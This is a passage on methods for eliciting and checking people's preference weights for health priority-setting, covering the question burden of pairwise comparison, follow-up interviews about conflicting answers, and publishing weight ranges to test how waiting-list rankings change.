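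As a check, the survey could follow the choices by asking how many extra life-years would make up for four years of waiting, or by using swing weighting. The answers may differ from the choices for reasons unrelated to similarity, such as the prominence effect, so each format should include both matched and dissimilar pairs. That takes more of people's time. Comparing every pair of 15 items already takes 105 questions, as Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) note in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*. Their method re-ranks the items after every answer and stops when further questions are unlikely to matter. In simulations, stopping early saved 11% to 36% of the additional questions. But the method is meant to find the best item, not to measure all the weights, and it assumes that answers are equally noisy for every pair.

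When someone's answers conflict, an interviewer can show the person both answers and ask for a reason. This is the only one of these steps that can distinguish a considered view from a lapse. But it is slow, and it would probably have to follow a long series of questions, by which time the least patient people would have left. In the heart study, those who gave up did so after about eight questions.

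Finally, an agency can publish a range for each weight instead of a single number. If four years of waiting offset two life-years in some comparisons and six in others, the agency can rank the patients on its waiting list once with each figure and count how many change places. Ranking them twice takes little work, but the law may require one official score, and publishing a range gives every interest group a reason to argue for the end of the range that suits it. If many patients change places, the agency has to decide which kind of comparison should set the weight and explain its choice to the patients who move down.
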